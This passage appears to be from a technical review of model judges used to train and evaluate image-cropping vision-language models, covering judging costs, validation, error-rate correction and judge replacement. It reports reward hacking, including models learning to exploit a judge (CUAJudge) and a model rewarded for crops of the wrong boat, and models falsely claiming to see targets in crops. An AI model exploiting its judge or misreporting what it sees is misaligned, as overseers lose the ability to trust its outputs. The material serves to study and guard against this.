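where $a_{\text{crop}}$ and $a_{\text{whole}}$ are the model's accuracies with and without the correct crop, and $\delta$ is a minimum gain. During the training run itself, the model sees only the whole image and has to find the right region on its own.

In the harbour example, a model that can already see the green flag in the shrunken photograph would never train on this question. Suppose instead that the model is right 30 percent of the time from the photograph and 90 percent of the time when it has the right crop and reads it. Run A would then earn an average answer score of 0.9, while B, C and D would earn about 0.3. B scores this low because a model that denies seeing the flag has to fall back on the photograph. The answer score alone now separates A from B, which none of the crop rewards can do. D still earns no more than C for its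 honesty, but a model that recognises that its crop shows an empty quay can crop again, and on these questions a second attempt raises its average score.

Zheng and colleagues had used a similar filter for DeepEyes. They kept photograph questions that the starting model answered incorrectly from the whole image but correctly when given the correct crop. They applied the filter only once, before training, to part of their data. Such a selection goes out of date as the model improves. Zhao and colleagues repeated their filtering with the current model, and at each step between 18 and 28 percent of the candidates passed.

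They also add a small reward for answering without tools, the opposite of a tool bonus. If at least six of the 12 attempts at a question are right, and at least three of those made no tool call, each correct attempt earns 1.1 without a tool and 0.9 with one. This encourages the model to answer easy questions directly, whereas the *FaithEyes* reward would be higher for a run with a relevant but unnecessary crop.

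The ablations show what each part contributes to FaithTwI, the resulting model. Reading accuracy is the share of replaced crops on V* for which the model correctly reports whether the target is there.

| Training | Accuracy on HR-Bench 8K | Reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.3% | 94.5% |
| No reward for tool-free answers | 74.8% | 92.6% |
| No selection | 71.5% | not reported |
| Neither | 71.9% | 91.9% |
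| No unanswerable questions | 74.6% | 91.5% |
| No warm-up examples | 73.3% | 51.9% |

Selection helps accuracy. Without it, the reward for tool-free answers dominated, and the model used its tool in fewer than 1 percent of training runs by step 24. With the full method, access to the tool lowered accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 68.8 to 62.4 percent at the start of training. By the end, access raised accuracy from 71.5 to 77.3 percent.

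The results give less support to the idea that the choice of questions explains faithful reading. Dropping both selection and the extra reward lowers reading accuracy by 2.6 points, while dropping the 1,000 warm-up examples lowers it by 42.6 points. Although it still trains on questions selected for needing a crop, the model without warm-up claims to see the target in 96.3 percent of random crops, nearly as often as DeepEyes does. The warm-up examples teach the reading directly, since their text states after each crop whether the target is visible. Zhao and colleagues write that faithfulness can come from the right data without direct supervision of the reasoning. That is true of their reinforcement learning stage, but most of the reading ability comes from examples in which the reasoning is supervised word by word.

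A model judge also helped create those examples. It wrote the reasoning, checked each reply against the crop, and discarded examples that failed twice. When a judge is used this way, its mistakes can put some bad examples into the data, but the model being trained has no chance to search for more such mistakes.

FaithTwI also aims its crops well. Excluding unclear cases, the earlier calculation suggests that about 95 percent of its first crops on V* contain the target, compared with about 79 percent for CodeV, which was rewarded specifically for cropping the right objects. The warm-up examples include correct crops, so selection can't be the only reason for this accuracy. But good aim evidently doesn't require a reward for each crop.

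The method does need a correct crop for every training question. Zhao and colleagues obtain these with two models. SAM3, a segmentation model, locates small objects in large photographs, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, writes questions about them and checks the answers. These models also make mistakes, some of which form patterns that training can pick up. For example, "white" was the answer to too many questions about colour, so a model could have gained by guessing it. Zhao and colleagues therefore capped each answer at 10 percent of the selected questions of each type.

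## What does judging cost?

Evaluating a finished model often costs less than $50. A crop reward needs a verdict on every crop the model makes during training. This can cost thousands of dollars with an expensive judge, and it slows training.

### One-off evaluation

Young paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on 10,276 chains of thought, or about half a cent each. The detector that searches for word patterns cost nothing. Young also puts the marginal cost of the three-model panel at almost zero because it ran locally. Other researchers may not be able to run the panel locally, since Google doesn't release the weights of Gemini 3 Flash, and Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters.

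The same job would be much cheaper today. Sonnet received at most 8,000 characters of each chain, or roughly 2,000 tokens. With the question and instructions, a reasonable guess is 2,500 tokens per verdict, or about 26 million tokens for all 10,276 chains. Morph's *Anthropic API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so using it to give one-word verdicts on every chain would cost under $3. Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that can wait, which suits an evaluation.

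Judging a sample also saves money but gives less detail. At Young's price per chain, judging 400 randomly chosen chains would cost about $2 and give the overall rate to within 4.5 percentage points. But Young compares 12 models on five hints, so the sample would include only about seven chains for each combination of model and hint.

Evaluation becomes expensive when the judge is an agent that investigates each run. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared judges for agents that operate a computer, whose runs consist of many screenshots. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, was the most accurate judge on their benchmark, with an F1 of 77.9. The team's own nine-billion-parameter judge reached 74.2 at about a hundredth of the cost. The team limited the benchmark to 278 tasks because of the cost of running every multi-round judge on it.

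Human labels cost far more than most model verdicts. Young considered human labeling infeasible for 10,276 chains. If a person took two minutes per chain and earned $20 an hour, labeling the full set would take 343 hours and cost about $6,850, or 140 times as much as using Sonnet. Harder material takes much longer. Annotators spent more than 500 hours on Hard2Verify's 200 mathematics solutions, an average of more than two and a half hours each.

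### How many verdicts does training need?

Hou and colleagues trained CodeV for 200 steps with a batch size of 256 and eight runs per question. If the batch size counts questions, the total is

$$256 \times 8 \times 200 = 409{,}600 \text{ runs}$$

If it counts runs, the total is only 51,200, and every estimate below shrinks by a factor of eight.

*FaithEyes* found that the finished CodeV model averaged 1.3 tool calls per question on V* and 3.2 on HR-Bench 4K. At those rates, 409,600 runs would produce between 0.53 million and 1.31 million crops to judge.

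The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Hou and colleagues report that CodeV made three or more calls on at most 1 percent of questions in each of the three benchmarks. On HR-Bench 8K, their counts imply an average of about 1.6 calls, whereas *FaithEyes* found 3.1. Also, many training questions are about charts and diagrams, and the crop score stays near zero on questions that need no visual search, so the judge may have had less to assess on those questions.

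People could not supply this many verdicts. At five seconds per crop, even 0.53 million verdicts would take one person 740 hours, and training would have to pause at each step until people had judged that step's crops.

### What would the verdicts cost at current prices?

Image size largely determines the price of a crop verdict. A 1,008 by 1,008 pixel image takes up 1,296 tokens in the Qwen2.5-VL models. The table assumes 1,500 input tokens for the image and prompt, and 50 output tokens for a verdict with a short reason. The prices for the small open model and GPT-5-mini come from Wan and colleagues, and the Claude prices come from Morph.

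| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | 0.53 million verdicts | 1.31 million verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, 8–9 billion parameters | $0.04 / $0.20 | $37 | $92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $93 | $229 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $253 | $623 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,860 | $4,590 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $3,730 | $9,180 |

These figures are rough because providers count image tokens differently and crops vary enormously in size. In one CodeV run, the model cropped a pair of slippers and enlarged the result to 400 by 200 pixels, which is about 100 tokens. The 7,000-by-4,000-pixel crop from the recycling-bin run would take about 35,700 tokens at full size. A judge that reasons before it answers also costs more. With 500 output tokens instead of 50, the cost of a Sonnet 5.5 verdict would rise from 0.35 to 0.8 cents.

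CodeV's reinforcement learning took 36 hours on eight H200s, or 288 GPU hours. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, that comes to $864. Judging with Haiku 5.5 would add between a tenth and a quarter to that cost, while judging with Sonnet 5.5 would cost two to five times as much as the training.

Repeating each judgment multiplies the cost. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o make each judgment five times, so their two checks require 1,910 requests for one model on V*. Those requests would cost about $7 at Sonnet 5.5's rate. Judging every crop in training five times would cost between $9,300 and $23,000.

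Showing the judge the whole photograph can reveal that a crop shows the wrong boat, but it is also expensive unless the provider stores the photograph between requests. An average V* photograph takes about 4,500 tokens, so sending one with each of 0.53 million crops would add about $4,800 at Sonnet 5.5's rate. All eight runs of a question use the same photograph, though, and Anthropic charges a twentieth of Sonnet 5.5's normal input price for rereading stored text or images. If the judge handles all the crops for a question within a few minutes, the extra cost falls to about $800.

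### Hardware and delay

Many research teams run the judge on their own GPUs instead. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 32-billion-parameter judge used for CodeV's crops take up about 64 gigabytes, so they require at least one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. *FaithEyes* scores answers with a 72-billion-parameter model, whose weights take up 144 gigabytes and require at least two such GPUs. It evaluates crops with a 235-billion-parameter model, whose weights take up 470 gigabytes and require at least six. Processing requests takes additional memory.

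Hou and colleagues list the "additional deployment costs" of a static judge among their limitations. Elsewhere they write that their method adds no deployment burden, because training on open-ended questions already needs a judge for the answers. The two statements are compatible if the same server does both jobs, but that server would then handle at least twice as many requests, because each run has at most one answer to judge and the method adds a verdict for each crop. It's unclear whether the 288 GPU hours include the judge's hardware.

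Judges vary widely in how much hardware they need. *RLAR* (2026), which trains language models with several reward models, used eight A100 GPUs to serve the reward models and eight H100s for training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which studies how models exploit judges of text, ran the trainer, the response generator and the judge on one GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. Its main runs each covered 76,800 responses and took 4.8 hours on average.

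Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) give the most direct measurement of the time and computing a judge adds to training, in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They trained a model to answer questions by searching documents, and had GPT-oss-120B judge its search rounds. Training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs without the judge and 11.7 hours on five GPUs with it, so the judge made training a third longer and raised GPU hours by two thirds, from about 35 to 59.

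The time a judge takes can matter more than its price. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes 26-hour training runs in which the judge took up most of the time, even after the researchers had moved it to a fast hosted service, because it received a separate request for each rubric criterion.

Running the judge while the model is still running removes part of the delay. Wan and colleagues had their judge process each screenshot as soon as it arrived. This cut the overhead, most of which was time spent waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction. *RRC* (2026), which trains language models on a judge's rankings, similarly overlaps judging with training and runs several copies of the judge in parallel.

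CodeV's design would allow this overlap, because its judge needs only the question and the crop, so it can start while the model is still writing. In *FaithEyes*, the model reads the verdict before it continues, so each run has to wait for the judge.

### Cheaper ways to judge

The simplest way to save money is to use a smaller judge. Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5, but a weaker judge makes more mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit, and CodeV was somewhat less accurate when trained with GPT-5-nano as its judge.

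A program can also handle the easy cases first. *FaithEyes* compares each answer with the reference by rule and uses the 72-billion-parameter judge only when the rule finds no match. Similarly, a program could reject crop calls that crashed or returned no image before they reach the judge. Accepting items by rule is riskier. In Young's pipeline, this removed most of the panel's work but also produced most of the disputed verdicts on the professor hint.

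A trainer can reduce the number of verdicts by judging only some attempts. But if only some attempts at the same question are judged, those with a crop score have an unfair advantage over those without one. It's better to judge every attempt at a random quarter of the questions, which would cut the lower estimate for CodeV from 0.53 million verdicts to 0.13 million. The drawback is that training would then reward only the answer on the other questions.

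Another option is to judge only successful runs. Wang, Xi and colleagues use the judge's scores only when the final answer is right, because they found it hard to tell which search caused a failure. The scores determine which rounds of a successful run get the most credit, but do not add to the reward. Giving a separate crop bonus only for successful runs would bring back the rule that *FaithEyes* abandoned after its model stopped using tools.

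Putting several images into one request means sending the instructions only once, but it can make the verdict less accurate. Wan and colleagues gave a judge the one screenshot that settled each case, then added others from the same run. The judge's F1 fell from 68 to 61, and it accepted more failed runs. Adding images of pure noise did not have this effect, so the problem seems to be distracting content rather than the length of the request. A judge that receives all of a run's crops at once may have the same weakness.

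### Training a dedicated judge

A team that expects to need millions of verdicts can train its own judge, but the initial cost is substantial. Wan and colleagues trained theirs for about 41 hours on eight A6000 GPUs, or 328 GPU hours. That is more than CodeV's entire reinforcement learning stage took, though on slower GPUs. They also paid for larger models to produce the training examples. *REAL* (2026) reports that Prometheus 2, an earlier judge with seven billion parameters, took 800 GPU hours to train. Training a judge makes financial sense only if the team reuses it across many training runs.

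A judge takes even less compute if it outputs only a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, finds that models which write their judgments can be about five times slower than those that return only a number. *PAIR* (2026) scores each step of an agent's run with two small trained classifiers called probes. It estimates that these would take about two and a half minutes for a large training run, compared with 107 GPU hours for a model judge. A score alone gives no explanation that a person could check. A probe trained before reinforcement learning may also become less accurate as the model starts to behave in new ways.

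Training a judge doesn't necessarily make it easier to exploit. Wan and colleagues compared each judge's pass rate with a fixed program's as the model trained. With CUAJudge, an existing judge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the program's by only 5.1. With the judge they trained themselves, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points. The program makes mistakes too, but the 25-point gap is a strong sign that the model had learned to exploit CUAJudge.

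### Self-judging

*FaithEyes* avoids a separate crop judge by having the model check its own crops, at about 1,500 tokens per check. Training still uses the 72-billion-parameter judge to score some answers and check whether they follow from the reasoning. *FaithEyes* describes its training as requiring no more resources than that of earlier systems, but this applies only to the judging. Its reinforcement learning took about 1,361 GPU hours on H800s, nearly five times CodeV's 288 on H200s, though the two runs also differed in length and data.

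The saving is clearer when the finished model answers questions. The table gives the average tokens per question, with tool calls in brackets. The FaithEyes figures include the self-checks.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 4,726 (1.0) | 15,499 (1.0) | 16,514 (1.0) |
| CodeV | 5,340 (1.3) | 22,505 (3.2) | 31,088 (3.1) |
| FaithEyes | 4,020 (0.9) | 12,580 (0.9) | 14,269 (0.8) |

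FaithEyes uses 24.7 percent fewer tokens than CodeV on V*, 44.1 percent fewer on HR-Bench 4K and 54.1 percent fewer on HR-Bench 8K, even though CodeV runs no judge at this stage. FaithEyes makes fewer crops and discards those it finds unhelpful, so it doesn't process them again at every later step. It uses only 14 to 19 percent fewer tokens than DeepEyes, which also makes about one crop per question. Much of the larger difference from CodeV therefore depends on the figure of three calls per question for CodeV on HR-Bench, a figure that Hou and colleagues' own counts don't support.

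The main risk is that the model and its judge make the same mistakes. If the model takes a buoy for a boat when it chooses where to crop, it will probably do so again when it checks the crop, and the wrong crop will earn a reward. The model can also reject a good crop and continue without it, which does harm even after training. Self-checks can't measure how often either mistake happens, so a team that saves money by using them in training still has to pay for an independent judge or human labels when it evaluates the model.

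## How can a judge be tested and its errors corrected?

Testing a judge on items with known answers shows how often it misses faults and how often it raises false alarms. A researcher can then use those two rates to correct the judge's estimate of the share of faulty items in a much larger set.

### Validating a judge

The researcher first defines the property precisely enough that two people would label the same item the same way, because no later step can repair a vague definition. On the hint tests, Young's three classifiers gave rates from 69.7 to 82.6 percent partly because they applied different standards. Correcting the classifiers' errors would not make the rates agree until someone chose one standard.

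The judge's prompt should then ask about that property alone. Several wordings are worth trying, because Jia and Mu found that wording alone could change a rate greatly. The items used to choose a wording should stay out of the final test, or the chosen wording will look better than it is.

Next, people label a random sample of real runs from every model in the comparison, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should see everything needed to settle the question, including material the judge doesn't receive. If they see only the crop, they may accept a flag on the wrong boat just as the judge does, and the judge will look accurate. At least two people should label part of the sample, because frequent disagreement between them suggests the definition is still unclear.

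A random sample may contain too few faults. If 5 percent of runs are faulty, 200 labels will include only about ten faulty runs, so the researcher should add items already known to be faulty or sound. For reasoning, these could be texts with planted errors, the undamaged originals and harmless rewordings. For image crops, some could show the right target and others an empty area or a similar but wrong object.

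The researcher can now measure the detection rate and false alarm rate separately for each judged model and each kind of fault. Small samples can mislead. A judge that raises no false alarms on 20 sound items could still have a false alarm rate as high as 14 percent.

The last step is to freeze the judge, which means recording the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the rule for unreadable replies. Changing either the model or the prompt can shift the scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell whether a judged system or its judge has changed. It simulates judge drift by using a smaller model in one test and, in another, by prompting the same model to choose the lower score when two scores seem to fit.

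A hosted model can't always be frozen. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that a version upgrade moved scores by up to 13 percent of the scale, and the researchers lost access to one judge partway through the study. Rescoring the same 20 essays on a schedule caught four of the five shifts they observed. The audit also found that averaging repeated calls makes a score more stable but not more accurate.

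### Correcting a reported rate

Let $t$ be the true share of faulty items, $d$ the judge's detection rate and $f$ its false alarm rate. The judge flags a share $d$ of the faulty items and a share $f$ of the sound ones, so the rate it reports is

$$r = t\,d + (1 - t)\,f$$

Solving for $t$ gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{r - f}{d - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The formula divides by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so the correction becomes unstable when a judge can barely tell faulty items from sound ones.

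The table applies the formula to the error rates that Mittal and Arike measured on single steps with planted errors. It assumes that 24 percent of the steps are truly faulty.

| Judge | Detection | False alarms | Reported rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 28.5% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 30.0% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 45.2% | 24% |

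DeepSeek flags faults at nearly twice the true rate, because half of its flags are false alarms. The bias also depends on how common faults are. By the same formula, o4-mini overestimates the fault rate when fewer than about 57 percent of steps are faulty and underestimates it above that point.

### How precise is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the judged items and from the labelled items used to measure the judge's errors. With $n$ judged items, $m_1$ labelled faulty items and $m_0$ labelled sound items, its variance is approximately

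$$\frac{1}{(d-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{t^2 d(1-d)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-t)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

Suppose each judge in the table checks 1,000 new steps. With 450 steps known to be faulty and 450 known to be sound, the 95 percent interval is 24 ± 4 points for o4-mini and 24 ± 7 points for DeepSeek. With only 50 of each, the margins grow to 9 points for o4-mini and 16 for DeepSeek.

When most items are sound, errors in the estimated false alarm rate matter most. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, for instance ten sound and ten faulty items, and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two kinds. For o4-mini in this example, the best split is about 3.5 sound items for every faulty one.

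Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are needed for an interval narrower than 0.1, but their example is unusually favourable. The judge's raw score is so low that the corrected accuracy is zero, and the interval is narrower because it excludes negative values. If the same judge's raw score were 0.5, their formula would give an interval about 0.21 wide with 200 labels.

People could also use their labels to estimate the fault rate directly, without a judge. At a true fault rate of 24 percent, 100 random labels used to correct unlimited verdicts from o4-mini give an estimate about as precise as 137 labels used directly. With DeepSeek's error rates, the same 100 labels are only as useful as about 45 used directly, so the human labels alone would give a better estimate. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to beat direct labelling on Chatbot Arena, a set of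 human preferences between chatbot replies, but that GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new items as on the labelled ones. That assumption can fail even within one benchmark. When o4-mini checked whole solutions instead of single steps, its false alarm rate rose from 10.4 to 40.4 percent. If 24 percent of whole solutions contained an error like the planted ones, o4-mini would flag 53 percent of them. Correcting that figure with the single-step error rates would leave it at 53 percent.

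A difference in how common faults are between the labelled items and the new ones does not by itself make the corrected rate wrong. This matters for planted errors, since the researcher chooses how many to include. Prediction-powered inference, a common alternative, needs the labelled items to be a random sample from the runs whose rate it estimates. In its basic form, it takes the judge's average on the new items and adds the average difference between the true labels and the verdicts on the labelled items. If half of the labelled steps were faulty, this method would return 29 percent for o4-mini and 33 percent for DeepSeek in the example above, instead of 24 percent.

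Comparing models adds another risk, because a judge may grade one model's outputs more accurately than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
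|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Same correction for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Separate correction for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was ahead of Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it well behind, and the shared correction put it even further behind. The 95 percent interval for the shared correction, −49.3 to −19.4, excluded the true difference. The judge's detection rate minus its false alarm rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so one set of error rates could not describe both. Correcting each model's verdicts separately removed this false confidence, but the resulting interval, −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to show which model was ahead.

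PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they match the labels poorly. In biology, it put the right model ahead but overstated the lead, and the true value fell just outside its interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion when those rates differ between models. A shared correction can still be wrong when the rates appear similar. In mathematics, the difference between the two models' rates was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead that did not exist.

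Planted errors are most useful for choosing a judge and finding the kinds of error it misses. Human labels on a random sample of each model's outputs are safer for correcting a published comparison.

The correction can also fail during training while the judge stays frozen. In the earlier example, a model learned to crop the largest boat instead of the smallest, and the judge passed 90 percent of those crops. Suppose researchers had measured the judge's error rates before training, when every bad crop showed empty quay, and found that it passed 95 percent of good crops and 5 percent of bad ones. With passes in place of flags, the formula gives

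$$\frac{0.90 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} = 0.94$$

The corrected rate of good crops is 94 percent, but the true rate is zero. A team that tracks faithfulness during training therefore needs new labels from later checkpoints.

### A check on 16 outputs

Published studies often validate their judges much less thoroughly than this. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with few examples or unreliable rewards. They argue that models that learn well under these conditions start with more faithful reasoning. Their judge, OpenAI's o3, labels a response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, depending on how well the written reasoning supports the final answer. It doesn't test whether that reasoning produced the answer.

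To check o3, they compared its labels with those of two other judges on 16 outputs. Cohen's kappa was 0.752 with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.649 with Gemini 3 Flash. Rahman and colleagues give no intervals, but a rough estimate is possible. If chance agreement was about 50 percent, these values correspond to roughly 14 and 13 matching labels out of 16. The standard approximation then gives 95 percent ranges of about 0.4 to 1 and 0.3 to 1, and a single changed label would move kappa by about 0.12. The difference between the two values could come from one output. (If the team used 16 outputs at each of its three training checkpoints, or 48 in all, the ranges would narrow to about 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.9.)

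These outputs all came from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on eight mathematics problems. The main argument, however, relies on Llama's reasoning being less faithful than Qwen's. The check can't show whether o3 judges Llama's reasoning equally well, and a difference of that kind reversed Fiedler's biology comparison. Rahman and colleagues also checked some labels by hand and report "fair alignment" with the judges, but they give no numbers. This validation adds little support for their finding, though the finding may well be right.

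### Why agreement is not accuracy

A larger sample would make the kappas more precise, but it wouldn't show that the judges are right. Suppose two judges check 100 crops, of which 40 show the right boat, 30 show the wrong boat and 30 show an empty quay. If neither judge can tell the boats apart, both pass the 70 crops that show a boat and reject the other 30. Their kappa is 1 because they always agree, but both are wrong about the 30 crops that show the wrong boat.

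Model judges make the same errors surprisingly often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The task resembles checking a step in a chain of thought. The reference label for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

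$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. If the judges had made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong on 9.1 percent of the pairs. The expected rate for independent judges was 0.02 percent.

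Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The two most strongly correlated judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the average correlation. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people rejected, since the sample deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges amounted to only 2.67 independent votes.

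The judges in C2-Faith show a milder version of the same pattern, as they tended to catch the same errors. The share of planted errors that all three caught was 79.8 percent, compared with about 72 percent if their misses on single steps were independent.

A panel of judges can still help, because strong disagreement identifies items that a person should check, and the panel may outperform an average single judge. But even when the judges agree, human labels or planted faults are needed to show that they are right.

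### What changes when the judge is replaced?

In July 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang) tested whether a newer or larger judge solves these problems. It compared eight judges: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2. The four datasets contained judgments about answers, none of them about faithfulness. Two additional reference judges, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, scored highest in the table.

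| Dataset | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The largest Qwen judge was much better than the smallest on LLMBar, which contains deliberately misleading pairs of answers, but no better on PandaLM. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a reliable improvement, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. On the three datasets of paired answers, accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between successive MiniMax releases.

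More accurate judges were less biased, but they still showed some bias. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0 percent of its verdicts and MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 percent. Adding harmless filler to an answer swayed the smallest Qwen judge 54.7 percent of the time and the MiniMax judges about 13 percent.

Asking the same judge several times also helped little. Errors in repeated verdicts on LLMBar had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

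Debates between judges seemed to help much more, by up to 31.7 points, but the program had counted every unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A. Some of the gain may therefore reflect replies that the program failed to read at first, and it did not log how many there were. The rule for unreadable replies therefore belongs in the frozen protocol.

### An old judge or a new one?

A newer judge may detect what a fixed one misses, but switching judges makes old and new scores hard to compare. It is also hard to predict whether scores will rise or fall, and by how much. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals.

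Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5 and separated sound proposals from flawed ones better. Gemma 4 also separated them better than Gemma 3, but it scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so adding a constant to the old scores could not reproduce the new ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each one. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. A validation therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

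Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a fixed labelled set, which takes about 200 calls, before using it. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it. If it ranks items differently from the old judge, the team should rescore everything or keep the old one. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, the team can adjust them. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two further pairs of models. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test correctly showed stricter scoring, but it put the shift at 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 on a larger pool.

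For an evaluation, a team can avoid most of the trade-off by saving complete runs, including the original image and every crop. The team can then score both old and new runs with the new judge and measure that judge's error rates on the existing human labels. The old scores remain useful for checking earlier publications, but the team should not plot them on the same trend line as the new ones.

Replacing the judge during training changes the reward, so a later improvement in scores might come from the new judge instead of the model. It is better to keep the reward judge fixed throughout training and have a newer judge score saved runs from several checkpoints. People should label a sample of runs from the same checkpoints, because the newer judge may share the old one's mistakes.
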